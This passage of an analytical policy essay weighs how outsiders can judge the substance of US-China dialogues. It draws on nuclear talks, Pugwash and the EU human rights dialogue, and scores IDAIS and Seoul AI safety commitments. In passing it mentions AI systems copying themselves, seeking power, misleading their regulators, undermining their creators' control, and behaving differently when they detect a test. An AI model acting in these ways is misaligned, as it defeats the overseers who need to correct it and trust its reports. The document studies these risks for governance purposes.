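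The accounts conflict on matters of fact as well. Yao reports that after several rounds the Americans stopped disputing that China's no-first-use pledge was genuine, though they doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. Santoro and Gromoll report that Americans gave the pledge little weight and considered it an unverifiable political statement. Yao dates the best years from 2009 to 2017 and blames the decline on the Trump administration. Roberts thinks the limits were already visible in 2009, when the group had a long list of misperceptions and found that leaders showed no interest in correcting them.

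None of these authors is neutral. Santoro helped organise the series, as Roberts did for a time, and DTRA funded both the talks and Santoro and Gromoll's review. Their praise is therefore weaker evidence than their admissions of failure.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, attended unofficial US-China nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024, the first round held in person since the pandemic. Liu's account appeared in a Chinese magazine that September and is translated into English in Thomas, *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Liu takes progress to mean a shared framework for analysing nuclear risks, and by that measure the two sides were going backwards.

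Liu's main example is mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could still strike back after a nuclear attack. In earlier rounds, Liu writes, American scholars said Washington could accept its vulnerability to China but would not say so openly. Santoro and Gromoll, writing from the American side, also recall senior Americans calling mutual vulnerability an "objective fact" that no president could admit. The two accounts, written in different languages for different audiences, agree that Americans departed from their official line. In Shanghai, however, a well-known American scholar said the United States could accept retaliation with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds. Liu regards this as the loss of an old consensus. The Chinese still learned something they needed to know, even though the remark made agreement harder.

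Even candid statements can go out of date. According to Roberts, Chinese participants explained in the years around 2008 that Party leaders preferred improving their weapons to building many more, since a large increase would contradict China's "peaceful rise". By 2022, Santoro was describing a "crash nuclear build-up". The participants may have correctly described the policy at the time. They had also warned, more than once, that China would enlarge its arsenal if American missile defences grew, and that unlike the Soviet Union it could afford to.

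### Pugwash

Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. Historians have studied how they handled these ties, including Fabian Lüscher in a chapter on the "overlapping loyalties" of the early Soviet participants in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse 2020). An American's private notes from 1962 show how much those participants could differ from one another.

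In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, Brennan (1963) recounts a lunch with a Soviet general, Talensky. Talensky said that a friend of his, who commanded a division, had orders not to use nuclear weapons without permission but might use them anyway if the division were about to be destroyed. This was a remarkable admission about Soviet control of nuclear weapons, and Brennan immediately suggested fitting each weapon with a lock that only a distant headquarters could open.

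Talensky had objected that some clever fellow in the division would find a way round the lock. Brennan then tried the idea on other Soviet participants. Vasily Emelyanov, a former head of the atomic energy authority, said that it would still be possible to start a war. The physicist Igor Tamm, as far as Brennan could remember, called for general and complete disarmament. Only Lev Artsimovich, another physicist, studied the sketch for half a minute and pointed out that the headquarters would become an attractive target. Brennan had never before heard a Soviet participant respond to the substance of such a problem.

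By this test, one in four Soviet participants was thinking about the question. Brennan's sample is tiny, and the notes cover only the conversations Brennan found interesting. But the method was good, because asking several people the same unexpected technical question separates those who are working on it from those who are following a script or do not understand the subject.

The Americans had messages to deliver too. Brennan and a colleague handed out copies of a speech by the US deputy defence secretary, which a Pentagon official had arranged to have flown to London. At about the same time, the senior Soviet delegate, Topchiev, blamed Western imperialism for all his country's troubles, and Brennan thought the contrast embarrassed some of his colleagues.

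Unequal risks for participants may also have affected what the Pugwash conferences published. *Confronting the German Problem* (Kraft, 2020) describes how Pugwash statements began to criticise the Western alliance sharply. One possible explanation is that Western scientists could criticise their own side at little risk, while Soviet scientists could not criticise theirs.

### The EU–China human rights dialogue

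The European Union and China have held confidential talks on human rights since 1995, but neither side ever departed from its set positions. Kinzelbach (2015), in *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China*, reconstructed the history of the talks and judged the EU's impact "tenuous if not counter-productive". Kinzelbach reports drawing on almost seventy interviews and on records that outsiders do not normally see. According to the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute's *Human Rights Dialogues as Instruments of EU Foreign Policy*, these records included classified papers in the EU's archives in Florence and internal evaluations that the researchers requested from the EU.

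*Underestimating Bad Faith* (2014), Human Rights Watch's review of the book, quotes its finding that regular practice had turned a small group of Chinese officials into "human rights dialogue professionals", skilled at countering criticism. The Europeans meanwhile accepted more and more restrictions. They visited detention centres they knew were staged for visitors, and let Chinese officials decide whom the EU could invite to the accompanying seminars. In 2007 EU officials defended the talks internally by citing a Chinese claim that executions had fallen, without checking whether the claim was true or whether the fall had anything to do with the dialogue.

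Kinzelbach found that after nearly twenty years the two sides still disagreed on "principles, facts and process". Human Rights Watch's *EU's Rights Dialogue China Still Going Nowhere* (2025) reports almost no progress after 40 rounds. The organisation campaigns against the dialogue, so its opinion alone would prove little, but Kinzelbach's internal records support it. But those records are mainly European, so they reveal less about any argument the talks may have caused within the Chinese government.

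The nuclear experts moved beyond set positions in about four years, while the human rights delegates had not done so after twenty. The experts shared an interest in preventing accidental war, and most attended in a private capacity, whereas the delegates represented governments, one of which stood accused. An official AI dialogue could resemble either case, depending on whether delegates treat unsafe AI as a shared problem or as an accusation against one side.

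### Whether "candid" means anything

Diplomats often read "candid" in a readout as a polite word for disagreement. China's foreign ministry called the 39th round of the EU-China human rights dialogue "candid, profound and conducive to better mutual understanding", in a statement reproduced in Human Rights Without Frontiers' *EU-CHINA Human Rights Dialogue, a dialogue of the deaf*. If officials use the word for talks as unproductive as these, it is hardly evidence of substance. European officials use stock phrases too, such as the "in-depth exchanges" that the EU's diplomatic service reported at the 40th round in EEAS's *China* (2025).

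The subjects named in a readout are more useful than the adjectives describing the talks. In its account of that round, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected European "groundless accusations" about judicial procedure, labour rights and ethnic groups, and declared Xinjiang, Tibet, Hong Kong and individual court cases to be internal affairs. This confirmed that the Europeans had raised these subjects. Outsiders can check AI readouts in the same way, since one government may deny or resent something that the other left out.

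The public account of the latest US–China talks gives little evidence of how candid the discussion of AI was. American and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls their exchanges on trade "candid, in-depth and constructive". Its only sentence on AI, "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues", does not characterise the discussion or name a topic. The officials may have hardly discussed AI, or they may have agreed to keep the details private before the Washington summit, and the wording is not enough to tell which.

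### Traces that outsiders can find

Participants' later writing for readers at home is probably the best public evidence of candour. Liu's article describes a specific disagreement and how an American position changed, which would be difficult after a meeting of prepared speeches. Writing in one's own language also exposes an author to colleagues and censors who might ignore an English paper. If a text exists in two languages, a passage that is blunter or vaguer in one may show which audience the author was worried about.

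Reports by the organisers are easier to find but harder to interpret. For the nuclear talks, both sides agreed a brief news release after each meeting, and the American organisers published longer summaries of some rounds. Their titles include "Progress Despite Disagreements" (2011), "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue" (2015) and "Reaching an Inflection Point?" (2016). They are better evidence of growing American impatience than of Chinese candour.

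Dissent from a named person would be stronger evidence, but the Chatham House Rule and similar promises of anonymity make it rare. Reports usually quote anonymous participants instead. Santoro and Gromoll, for example, quote a Chinese participant who complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". Outsiders cannot check this quotation, but Roberts independently describes the same gap between Chinese experts and their leaders, which makes it more credible.

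### The Chinese essays of May 2026

Several Chinese experts published essays on AI between 11 and 14 May 2026, around the time of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing. AI Safety in China summarised them in English and noted that the essays do not state official policy but help shape domestic debate. Experts like these attend unofficial dialogues, so their essays are a fair test of how much candour outsiders can detect.

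None of the essays, as summarised, admits a weakness in China's own safety work, such as poor testing by a Chinese laboratory. Two authors do lower expectations. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework for cooperation with the United States "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. Neither clearly contradicts the Chinese government's official position.

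Chinese experts disagree somewhat about who should shape AI governance. The CICIR essay argues that only China and the United States have the resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective rules for AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against letting AI governance become a closed club of a few technological powers, and wants poorer countries included. The two positions are compatible, since two countries could lead a process open to all, but they clearly differ in emphasis.

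Cai also writes that China would exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, but would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. Foreign negotiators should take this limit seriously, since it probably reflects what Beijing will accept. But it does not depart from the official line, and a Chinese expert risks nothing by writing it.

Publishing any of these essays carried little risk at the time. Just before the summit, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, had described AI risks as a challenge that China and the United States share, and the Chinese ambassador had called for a "race to the top" on safety. In January, while official AI talks were still frozen, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had called for reviving them. That was somewhat bolder, though Zhao may have known that the policy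 was about to change. The essays are therefore weak evidence that Chinese experts speak freely in AI dialogues, but better evidence of which proposals they are free to discuss.

### When candour misleads

Governments sometimes authorise frank remarks to see how the other side reacts. At Pugwash, Talensky announced that the Soviet Union now had many mobile weapons, which an enemy would find hard to destroy. Brennan suspected that the claim might be untrue and that Talensky wanted Western participants to report it to their governments. But Brennan noticed that Talensky, who did not read English, knew the American theory behind such weapons. Somebody in Moscow must have translated or discussed the theory, so the Soviet military was probably taking it seriously even if Talensky's claim was false.

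Americans also used dialogues to test ideas. Roberts lists "floating a few trial balloons" among the benefits of the nuclear talks. Such a dialogue can still be substantive, since each side learns what the other is considering, but observers can mistake an authorised remark for a participant's private opinion. Organisers can also misjudge who influenced whom. Pugwash (1964) had "little doubt" that its discussions inspired a 1962 Soviet disarmament proposal, but similar ideas might have appeared at the conferences because Soviet participants were testing them for Moscow.

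Frank participants may also have no influence. By the later years of the nuclear talks, Chinese experts seemed unanimous in advising their leaders to accept official talks, and the Party rejected the advice. Their candour was real and taught the Americans a good deal about Chinese thinking, but anyone who took it as a forecast of Chinese policy was wrong for years. An observer of AI talks should therefore ask whether a candid participant has access to someone who makes decisions.

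Silence can mislead in the opposite direction, because participants who avoid a question in a formal session may answer it later. In one exercise about a collapse of the North Korean government, the leaders of the Chinese team avoided saying what China would do and asked what the United States would recommend. Outside the formal session, they confided that North Korea might find out if they discussed the matter. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the Chinese then indicated that any American intervention would need to have limited aims, as in the Gulf War of 1991, and leave the regime in place.

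## How specific and costly joint statements are

Outsiders rarely see how candid the talks were, but they can read the joint statement. Its existence is weak evidence that the dialogue was substantive, but its wording can be better evidence. If a clause is specific, readers can check a year later whether anyone did what it required. This is hard to do with a vague clause because almost any outcome would fit it.

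### How to read a clause

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) rates international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much power the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules. The scales can vary independently, so a voluntary code can be more precise than a binding treaty.

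Most statements from unofficial AI dialogues would get the lowest rating for obligation and delegation, because scientists can't bind their governments or appoint inspectors. Precision varies more, and a reader can judge it by asking who must act, by when, at whose expense, and who checks.

A clause such as "countries should keep AI under human control" leaves all of these questions unanswered. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes more specific rules for reporting incidents, from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that signs the code has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Anyone with access to the reports can check whether the developer met these deadlines.

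A simple score makes clauses easier to compare. Each of the four answers gets 0 points if it is missing, 1 if it is general or only implied, and 2 if an outsider could later tell whether the responsible party did what was required. The required act is scored the same way, for a maximum of ten points. A trigger such as "before deployment" earns 1 point for timing, and a date or a number of days earns 2. Two readers will sometimes differ by a point, so they should score separately and then compare their reasons.

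A recommendation's score measures only how fully it has been worked out. A proposal by scientists for an international audit earns points even though nobody has agreed to be audited.

### The IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2026

IDAIS has issued five statements, and nearly every clause recommends what others should do. All five deal with red lines or similar limits, so they can be compared fairly on this subject. These limits are things AI systems must never do or capability levels that should stop a release.

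The Oxford statement of October 2023, which CHAI published with its nineteen signatories, called for "clear red lines" and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. The signatories did not specify any red lines, but they said that developers of the most advanced models should satisfy regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross them.

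Five months later in Beijing, the scientists named five lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses;
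- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The line on copying is the most specific, because a laboratory can test whether a model copies itself without permission. Nobody could enforce the lines on power and weapons without first defining "unduly" and "substantially". The signatories also wanted countries to lose access to global markets if their rules fell short of common standards, "as determined by an international audit", but they did not say who would conduct the audit.

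The scientists turned to procedure in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that suggest a model is nearing a red line. If a model exceeded one, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe, before deploying it. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. The signatories left setting the thresholds for later.

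The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was mostly about AI systems that deceive people. According to the IDAIS summary, the signatories called on the international community to establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to evaluate and attack their own models before release and monitor them afterwards.

The latest meeting, held in London in April 2026, was about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals using AI to carry out attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), roughly "preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society", prints the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories recommended that governments and developers jointly set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, and that any model reaching one be tested and its release delayed. They wanted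 this in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

The table scores one clause from each statement, together with any provisions for enforcing it.

| Clause | Required act | Who must act | By when | At whose expense | Who checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford: shut down systems that cross red lines | 0 (no line named) | 1 (developers, governments) | 1 (before deployment) | 1 (developers, implied) | 1 (regulators) | 4 |
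| Beijing: no copying without human approval | 2 | 1 (developers, regulators) | 0 | 1 (developers, implied) | 1 (unnamed international auditor) | 5 |
| Venice: safety case above a threshold | 1 (no threshold set) | 1 (developers) | 1 (before deployment) | 1 (developers, implied) | 2 (auditors with defined access) | 6 |
| Shanghai: global verifiable red lines | 0 (no line named) | 0 ("international community") | 0 | 0 | 1 (proposed international body) | 1 |
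| London: cyber thresholds that delay release | 1 (no threshold set) | 2 (developers and governments, two of them named) | 1 (before release) | 1 (developers, implied) | 1 (national evaluators) | 6 |

The clauses became more specific from Oxford to Venice, but the series did not improve steadily after that. The scores depend on which clause is chosen, but Shanghai's call for developers to test and monitor their models would have scored about 4, still below Venice. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) also found that much of the Shanghai text echoed earlier statements. The Shanghai statement's main new claim was that some existing systems already try to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had mostly described such risks as future ones.

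The series' funding requests became vaguer over time. In Oxford the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. They repeated the one-third figure in Beijing. In Venice they wanted international safety funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, and in London they asked governments for "sustained" research funding without giving a figure. An accountant could check the one-third target if companies published their safety budgets, but could not check "a significant fraction" because it sets no threshold.

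Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presented the Venice statement as the most substantive consensus so far, while Futurism found it rather vague about the exact risks. Both assessments are reasonable, since the signatories said a lot about audits and safety cases and little about how a disaster would happen. However, Noema is not neutral, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the meeting, and the institute's president signed the statement.

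The London statement's strength, by contrast, is its detailed description of the threats, including a forecast that people with minimal resources will have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It also distinguishes between models that companies keep on their own servers and open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. For open-weight models, the signatories recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. A reader could check in 2027 whether the forecast was right and which developers filter their data.

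### What a signature costs the signer

A specific clause can still require little sacrifice from the people who sign it. None of the nineteen Oxford signatories listed a commercial AI developer as an employer, though one chaired the Beijing Academy of AI. The third of company budgets they wanted spent on safety would therefore have been mostly other people's money. Some of them study AI safety at universities and might have received part of the public funding they recommended. Signing was not a sacrifice for them, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

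The Beijing statement is a better test, because its signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Following the recommendation would have been extremely expensive for their companies. But an executive's signature on a scientists' statement does not commit the company, and the recommendation had no deadline, so signing required almost nothing of them at the time, though it could embarrass them later.

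Signing also seems to have been politically safe in China, so a Chinese scientist's signature reveals little about their willingness to take risks. The day after the scientists agreed on the Beijing text, they presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR.AI, which helped organise the series. That may partly have been politeness to visiting Turing Award winners, but state media also welcomed the statements. Gu (2025), in *确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* ("ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems to safeguard human well-being"), reported favourably on the Shanghai statement for Huanqiu, the website of the state-run *Global Times*. Tsinghua University publicised the London text in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*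 (Tsinghua IIIS, 2026).

Some clauses may have been riskier. Under the Beijing proposal, foreign auditors could find China's regulations inadequate and shut Chinese companies out of world markets. That is in tension with Beijing's insistence that countries choose their own rules, and with Cai Cuihong's later warning against frameworks that Washington defines alone. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the proposal anyway. As a former diplomat, she knows what such a clause implies, so her signature is more informative than a computer scientist's. Perhaps she accepted some risk, or perhaps nobody in the ministry took the proposal seriously enough to object.

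The London signatories wrote that delays were particularly important for open-weight models. Chinese companies compete largely by giving such models away, so delays could hurt them more than their American rivals. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang still endorsed the statement, but both are professors, and a company about to release a model would have had more to lose by endorsing it.

Vague statements are sometimes riskier to sign than specific ones. The Shanghai claim that existing systems show a tendency to "undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" doesn't require anyone to do anything. But its signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and the two companies' customers might reasonably ask whether it applied to the products they use. Anthropic publishes research on such failures, so the admission was probably less of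 a risk there than at a company that does not discuss them.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

A promise between governments can be specific and still depend on something neither can verify, such as intent. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge named the two parties, applied at once and forbade a particular kind of act, but it covered only theft committed with that intent.

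The difficulty was the word "intent". The United States wanted to stop Chinese hackers from stealing designs for Chinese companies, but also wanted to keep spying for national security, sometimes on foreign companies. The same intrusion could therefore be permitted or forbidden, depending on what the hackers meant to do with the files. If Chinese hackers copied jet engine plans, they might be working for the air force or for an airliner manufacturer, and a state-owned company could serve both. Neither government would accept the other's account of its motives. The two governments set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, but appointed nobody to decide whether a theft broke the pledge.

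Beijing made a concession by agreeing. Chinese officials had not previously accepted the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit, which the G20 also adopted two months after the agreement. But Beijing had always denied stealing trade secrets, so it was promising not to do something it already claimed not to do. It also had a strong incentive to sign because Washington was preparing sanctions.

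The evidence on compliance is ambiguous for the same reason. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and could also be explained by the reorganisation of the Chinese military and American indictments of its officers. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from technology companies on behalf of Chinese intelligence, and American officials accused China of breaking the pledge. China denied the accusations.

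Several proposed AI rules use terms that countries could interpret differently. A Chinese regulator and an American one could run the same test for self-copying and compare the results, but they might never agree on whether a model was seeking power "unduly". Researchers could settle some of these disagreements in advance. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong proposes that scientists from several countries work out which capabilities to test, what evidence to require before deployment, and how outsiders can check that evidence without seeing a company's model weights or trade secrets. A joint statement that specifies what evidence would show a violation deserves more credit than one with stronger wording but no test.

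### Promises that are easy to keep

States keep most of their treaty promises, often without any threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that this is because governments mostly promise what they would have done anyway, so they have little temptation to cheat. High compliance therefore doesn't show that enforcement matters little, as some scholars had concluded. Downs and colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

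Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI developers consider delaying each new model for extra safety tests. Each week of delay costs a developer 3 units in lost sales and benefits its rival by 4, because the rival can also take its time. If both wait, each gains 1 unit a week. A developer caught breaking the promise loses 6 units to bad publicity. Both will keep a promise to wait two weeks, since breaking it saves no more than those 6 units. An eight-week delay would be four times as good for both, but breaking that promise saves 24 units, so the threat of bad publicity won't prevent it. The developers therefore promise two weeks and keep the promise, but their record gives no reason to think they would keep a promise of eight.

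Defenders of modest agreements reply that these can lead to deeper ones. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to study the ozone layer and share information, but did not commit to cutting any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, and they later tightened this to a near-total ban. The convention had given them regular meetings and a legal framework to build on. New evidence of damage over Antarctica and the prospect of substitutes also helped. The protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted.

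Readers can tell whether a shallow statement was a first step only when later statements either tighten it or repeat it. The Beijing scientists made one promise about their own conduct that outsiders can check. They said that at future dialogues "we will build on this list" of red lines, and they partly did. The Venice text cites the Beijing lines and adds early-warning thresholds set below them, and the London text sets out detailed programmes on the subjects of two of the lines, weapons and cyberattacks. But neither text adds a line to the original five, and in Shanghai, sixteen months after proposing red lines, the scientists were again asking the world to establish them.

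### Scoring the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments include promises that outsiders can later check. Britain and South Korea announced them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 with sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, what threshold would make a risk intolerable, and how the company would keep risks below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

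On the ten-point scale above, the promise to publish scores 7, higher than any IDAIS clause. It specifies exactly what must be done, by which companies and by when, and implies that the companies bear the expense. It gets no points for checking because the companies appointed nobody to do it, though anyone can see whether a document has been published.

Zhang and colleagues count 20 signatories, of which twelve had published a framework by late 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The eight that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhipu's chief executive had also signed the Beijing statement two months before Seoul, so a prominent signature on one text did not reliably predict whether the company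 would carry out another.

The record looks slightly worse when we consider depth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already done the main thing they promised, because they had published frameworks before the summit. Among the other seventeen companies, nine published frameworks, which lowers the rate from 60 to 53 per cent. Some of the nine might have published without the pledge, because customers and regulators were asking similar questions.

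*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the documents' quality. It scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting passages, reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company or a sceptical reader can dispute any single judgement.

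Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
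| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The combined score answers the objection that the criteria are impossibly strict, since companies could triple the median by copying each other.

Many of the low scores come from wording that would also do badly on the four questions. Most companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who has the final say. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was a central part of the Seoul promise. Several measure their risk relative to what competitors have released, so their standards could all fall together.

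These percentages do not show how many Seoul promises the companies broke. The benchmark is far more demanding than the Seoul text, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of the scheme behind the benchmark. The study assesses what companies wrote, and a company might behave better or worse than its document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) instead scored the conduct of sixteen companies against promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six highest scorers, all with at least 66 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because the studies used different promises and standards.

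Companies can also rewrite their promises. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Anyone judging compliance should therefore keep dated copies.

Laws now complicate the test. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish frameworks, and it can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own. The law makes the obligation much stronger, but the frameworks are no more precise than before, and it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A framework that an American signatory publishes now may reflect Californian law rather than the company's good faith in Seoul.

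Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined a revised version in July 2025. The revision commits companies to preventing risks "in frontier fields" but, as Concordia AI points out, does not define those risks. It also drops the earlier references to AI agents and robots. The signatories' published practices are too generic to show what any one company does. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-affiliated institute that coordinates the commitments, plans to follow up on them through disclosure and testing, according to Secrss (2025). If it publishes test results for named companies, outsiders will be able to score these promises too.

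## Technical work that follows the meetings

Technical follow-up is work that participants or their institutions do themselves after the meeting, whereas a joint statement mostly recommends what other people should do. The work often leaves something outsiders can examine, such as a glossary, a set of test results or an instrument in the ground. The table lists six kinds of follow-up, starting with the least demanding.

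| Follow-up | What each side reveals | How the parties could fake it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | What it means by its own terms | Copy published definitions | Whether it covers disputed terms and explains differences |
| Shared research agenda | Which dangers its experts consider neglected | List every topic anybody likes | What the list leaves out, and who starts the research |
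| Co-authored paper | Methods, and how it reads the evidence | Add foreign names to finished work | Who did what, and whether any data are new |
| Joint test | Sites, models or staff, and results it cannot control | Choose easy conditions | Methods and raw data, and whether others can repeat the test |
| Exchange of incident data | Its own failures | Send trivial or already public cases | Whether reports arrived before the news did |
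| Changed laboratory procedure | What it will keep paying for | Rename an existing practice | Dated documents and test results from before and after |

The order is only a rule of thumb, because two institutes that test a toy model together reveal less than two laboratories that publish a new method.

### Agreeing on words

Participants in the US–China nuclear talks needed years to work out what the other side meant by "deterrence". A separate group of American and Chinese scientists tried to help others avoid this delay by compiling a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 terms. The National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, published in November 2008, drew on 20 years of joint discussions. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency sponsored the project. According to the National Academies, the plan was to define about 100 of the terms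 and only translate the rest.

Most entries just match a word to its equivalent, so the disputed ones are more informative. Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) reports that the Chinese scientists at first resisted including "assassin's mace", which they dismissed as American jargon. American strategists use the phrase for a supposed Chinese plan to beat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, for instance in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese scientists dropped their objection when they learned that Jiang Zemin, a former Chinese president, had used the phrase in a speech. The agreed definition still covers only a metal weapon and a metaphor for a special skill, and omits the strategy that interested the Americans. The experts had clearly argued about the term, and this definition let them end the argument politely.

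The National Academies says this project led to a glossary that the governments of the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain issued together in 2015. The Academies is describing its own success, but at least the later glossary is public, so anyone can compare it with the earlier one.

According to Brookings (2025), the Brookings–Tsinghua participants also noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions. The American and Chinese experts each wrote a glossary in response. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) calls the two glossaries "parallel", whereas China Daily, paraphrasing the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, reported a "shared glossary". The difference matters because a parallel glossary lets each side keep its own wording. Parallel definitions may still teach more than a forced compromise. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily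 that the point was "understanding why we define things differently".

Many American entries come straight from Pentagon dictionaries, so including them revealed nothing. For others, the American experts had to choose a definition. They define a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. Their definition of existential risk applies the same thresholds to the whole world. Many philosophers reserve that term for human extinction or something equally final, so a Chinese colleague who had read those philosophers would have misunderstood the Americans without this definition.

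Outsiders can read both glossaries and look for such gaps. For example, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, but the American entry does not. Outsiders can also check whether the work continues. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and that each then defined nine of them. The Americans added one more term in January 2026. The work is slow, but experts who only wanted publicity would probably have stopped after the first release.

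### Research agendas and joint papers

The Singapore Consensus is the clearest example of a shared research agenda in AI safety. Readers can compare its two editions using *Strengthening global AI Safety* for 2025 and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) for 2026.

| | 2025 edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | More than 100 | More than 100 |
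| Countries | 11 | 13 |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Companion report | None | Ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents |

The 2026 contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-affiliated institute that coordinates China's domestic safety commitments, also contributed, but no one from a US government agency did. All contributed as individuals, so the list shows who took part but does not commit their employers.

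Much of the new content responds to a year of accidents and misuse. The 2025 edition treated societal resilience, such as preparing hospitals and power grids for AI-assisted attacks, as part of control. The new edition gives resilience its own section because prevention alone had proved insufficient. The new priorities include safeguards for open-weight models and tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The companion report draws on developers' own practices, such as giving an AI agent only the permissions it needs.

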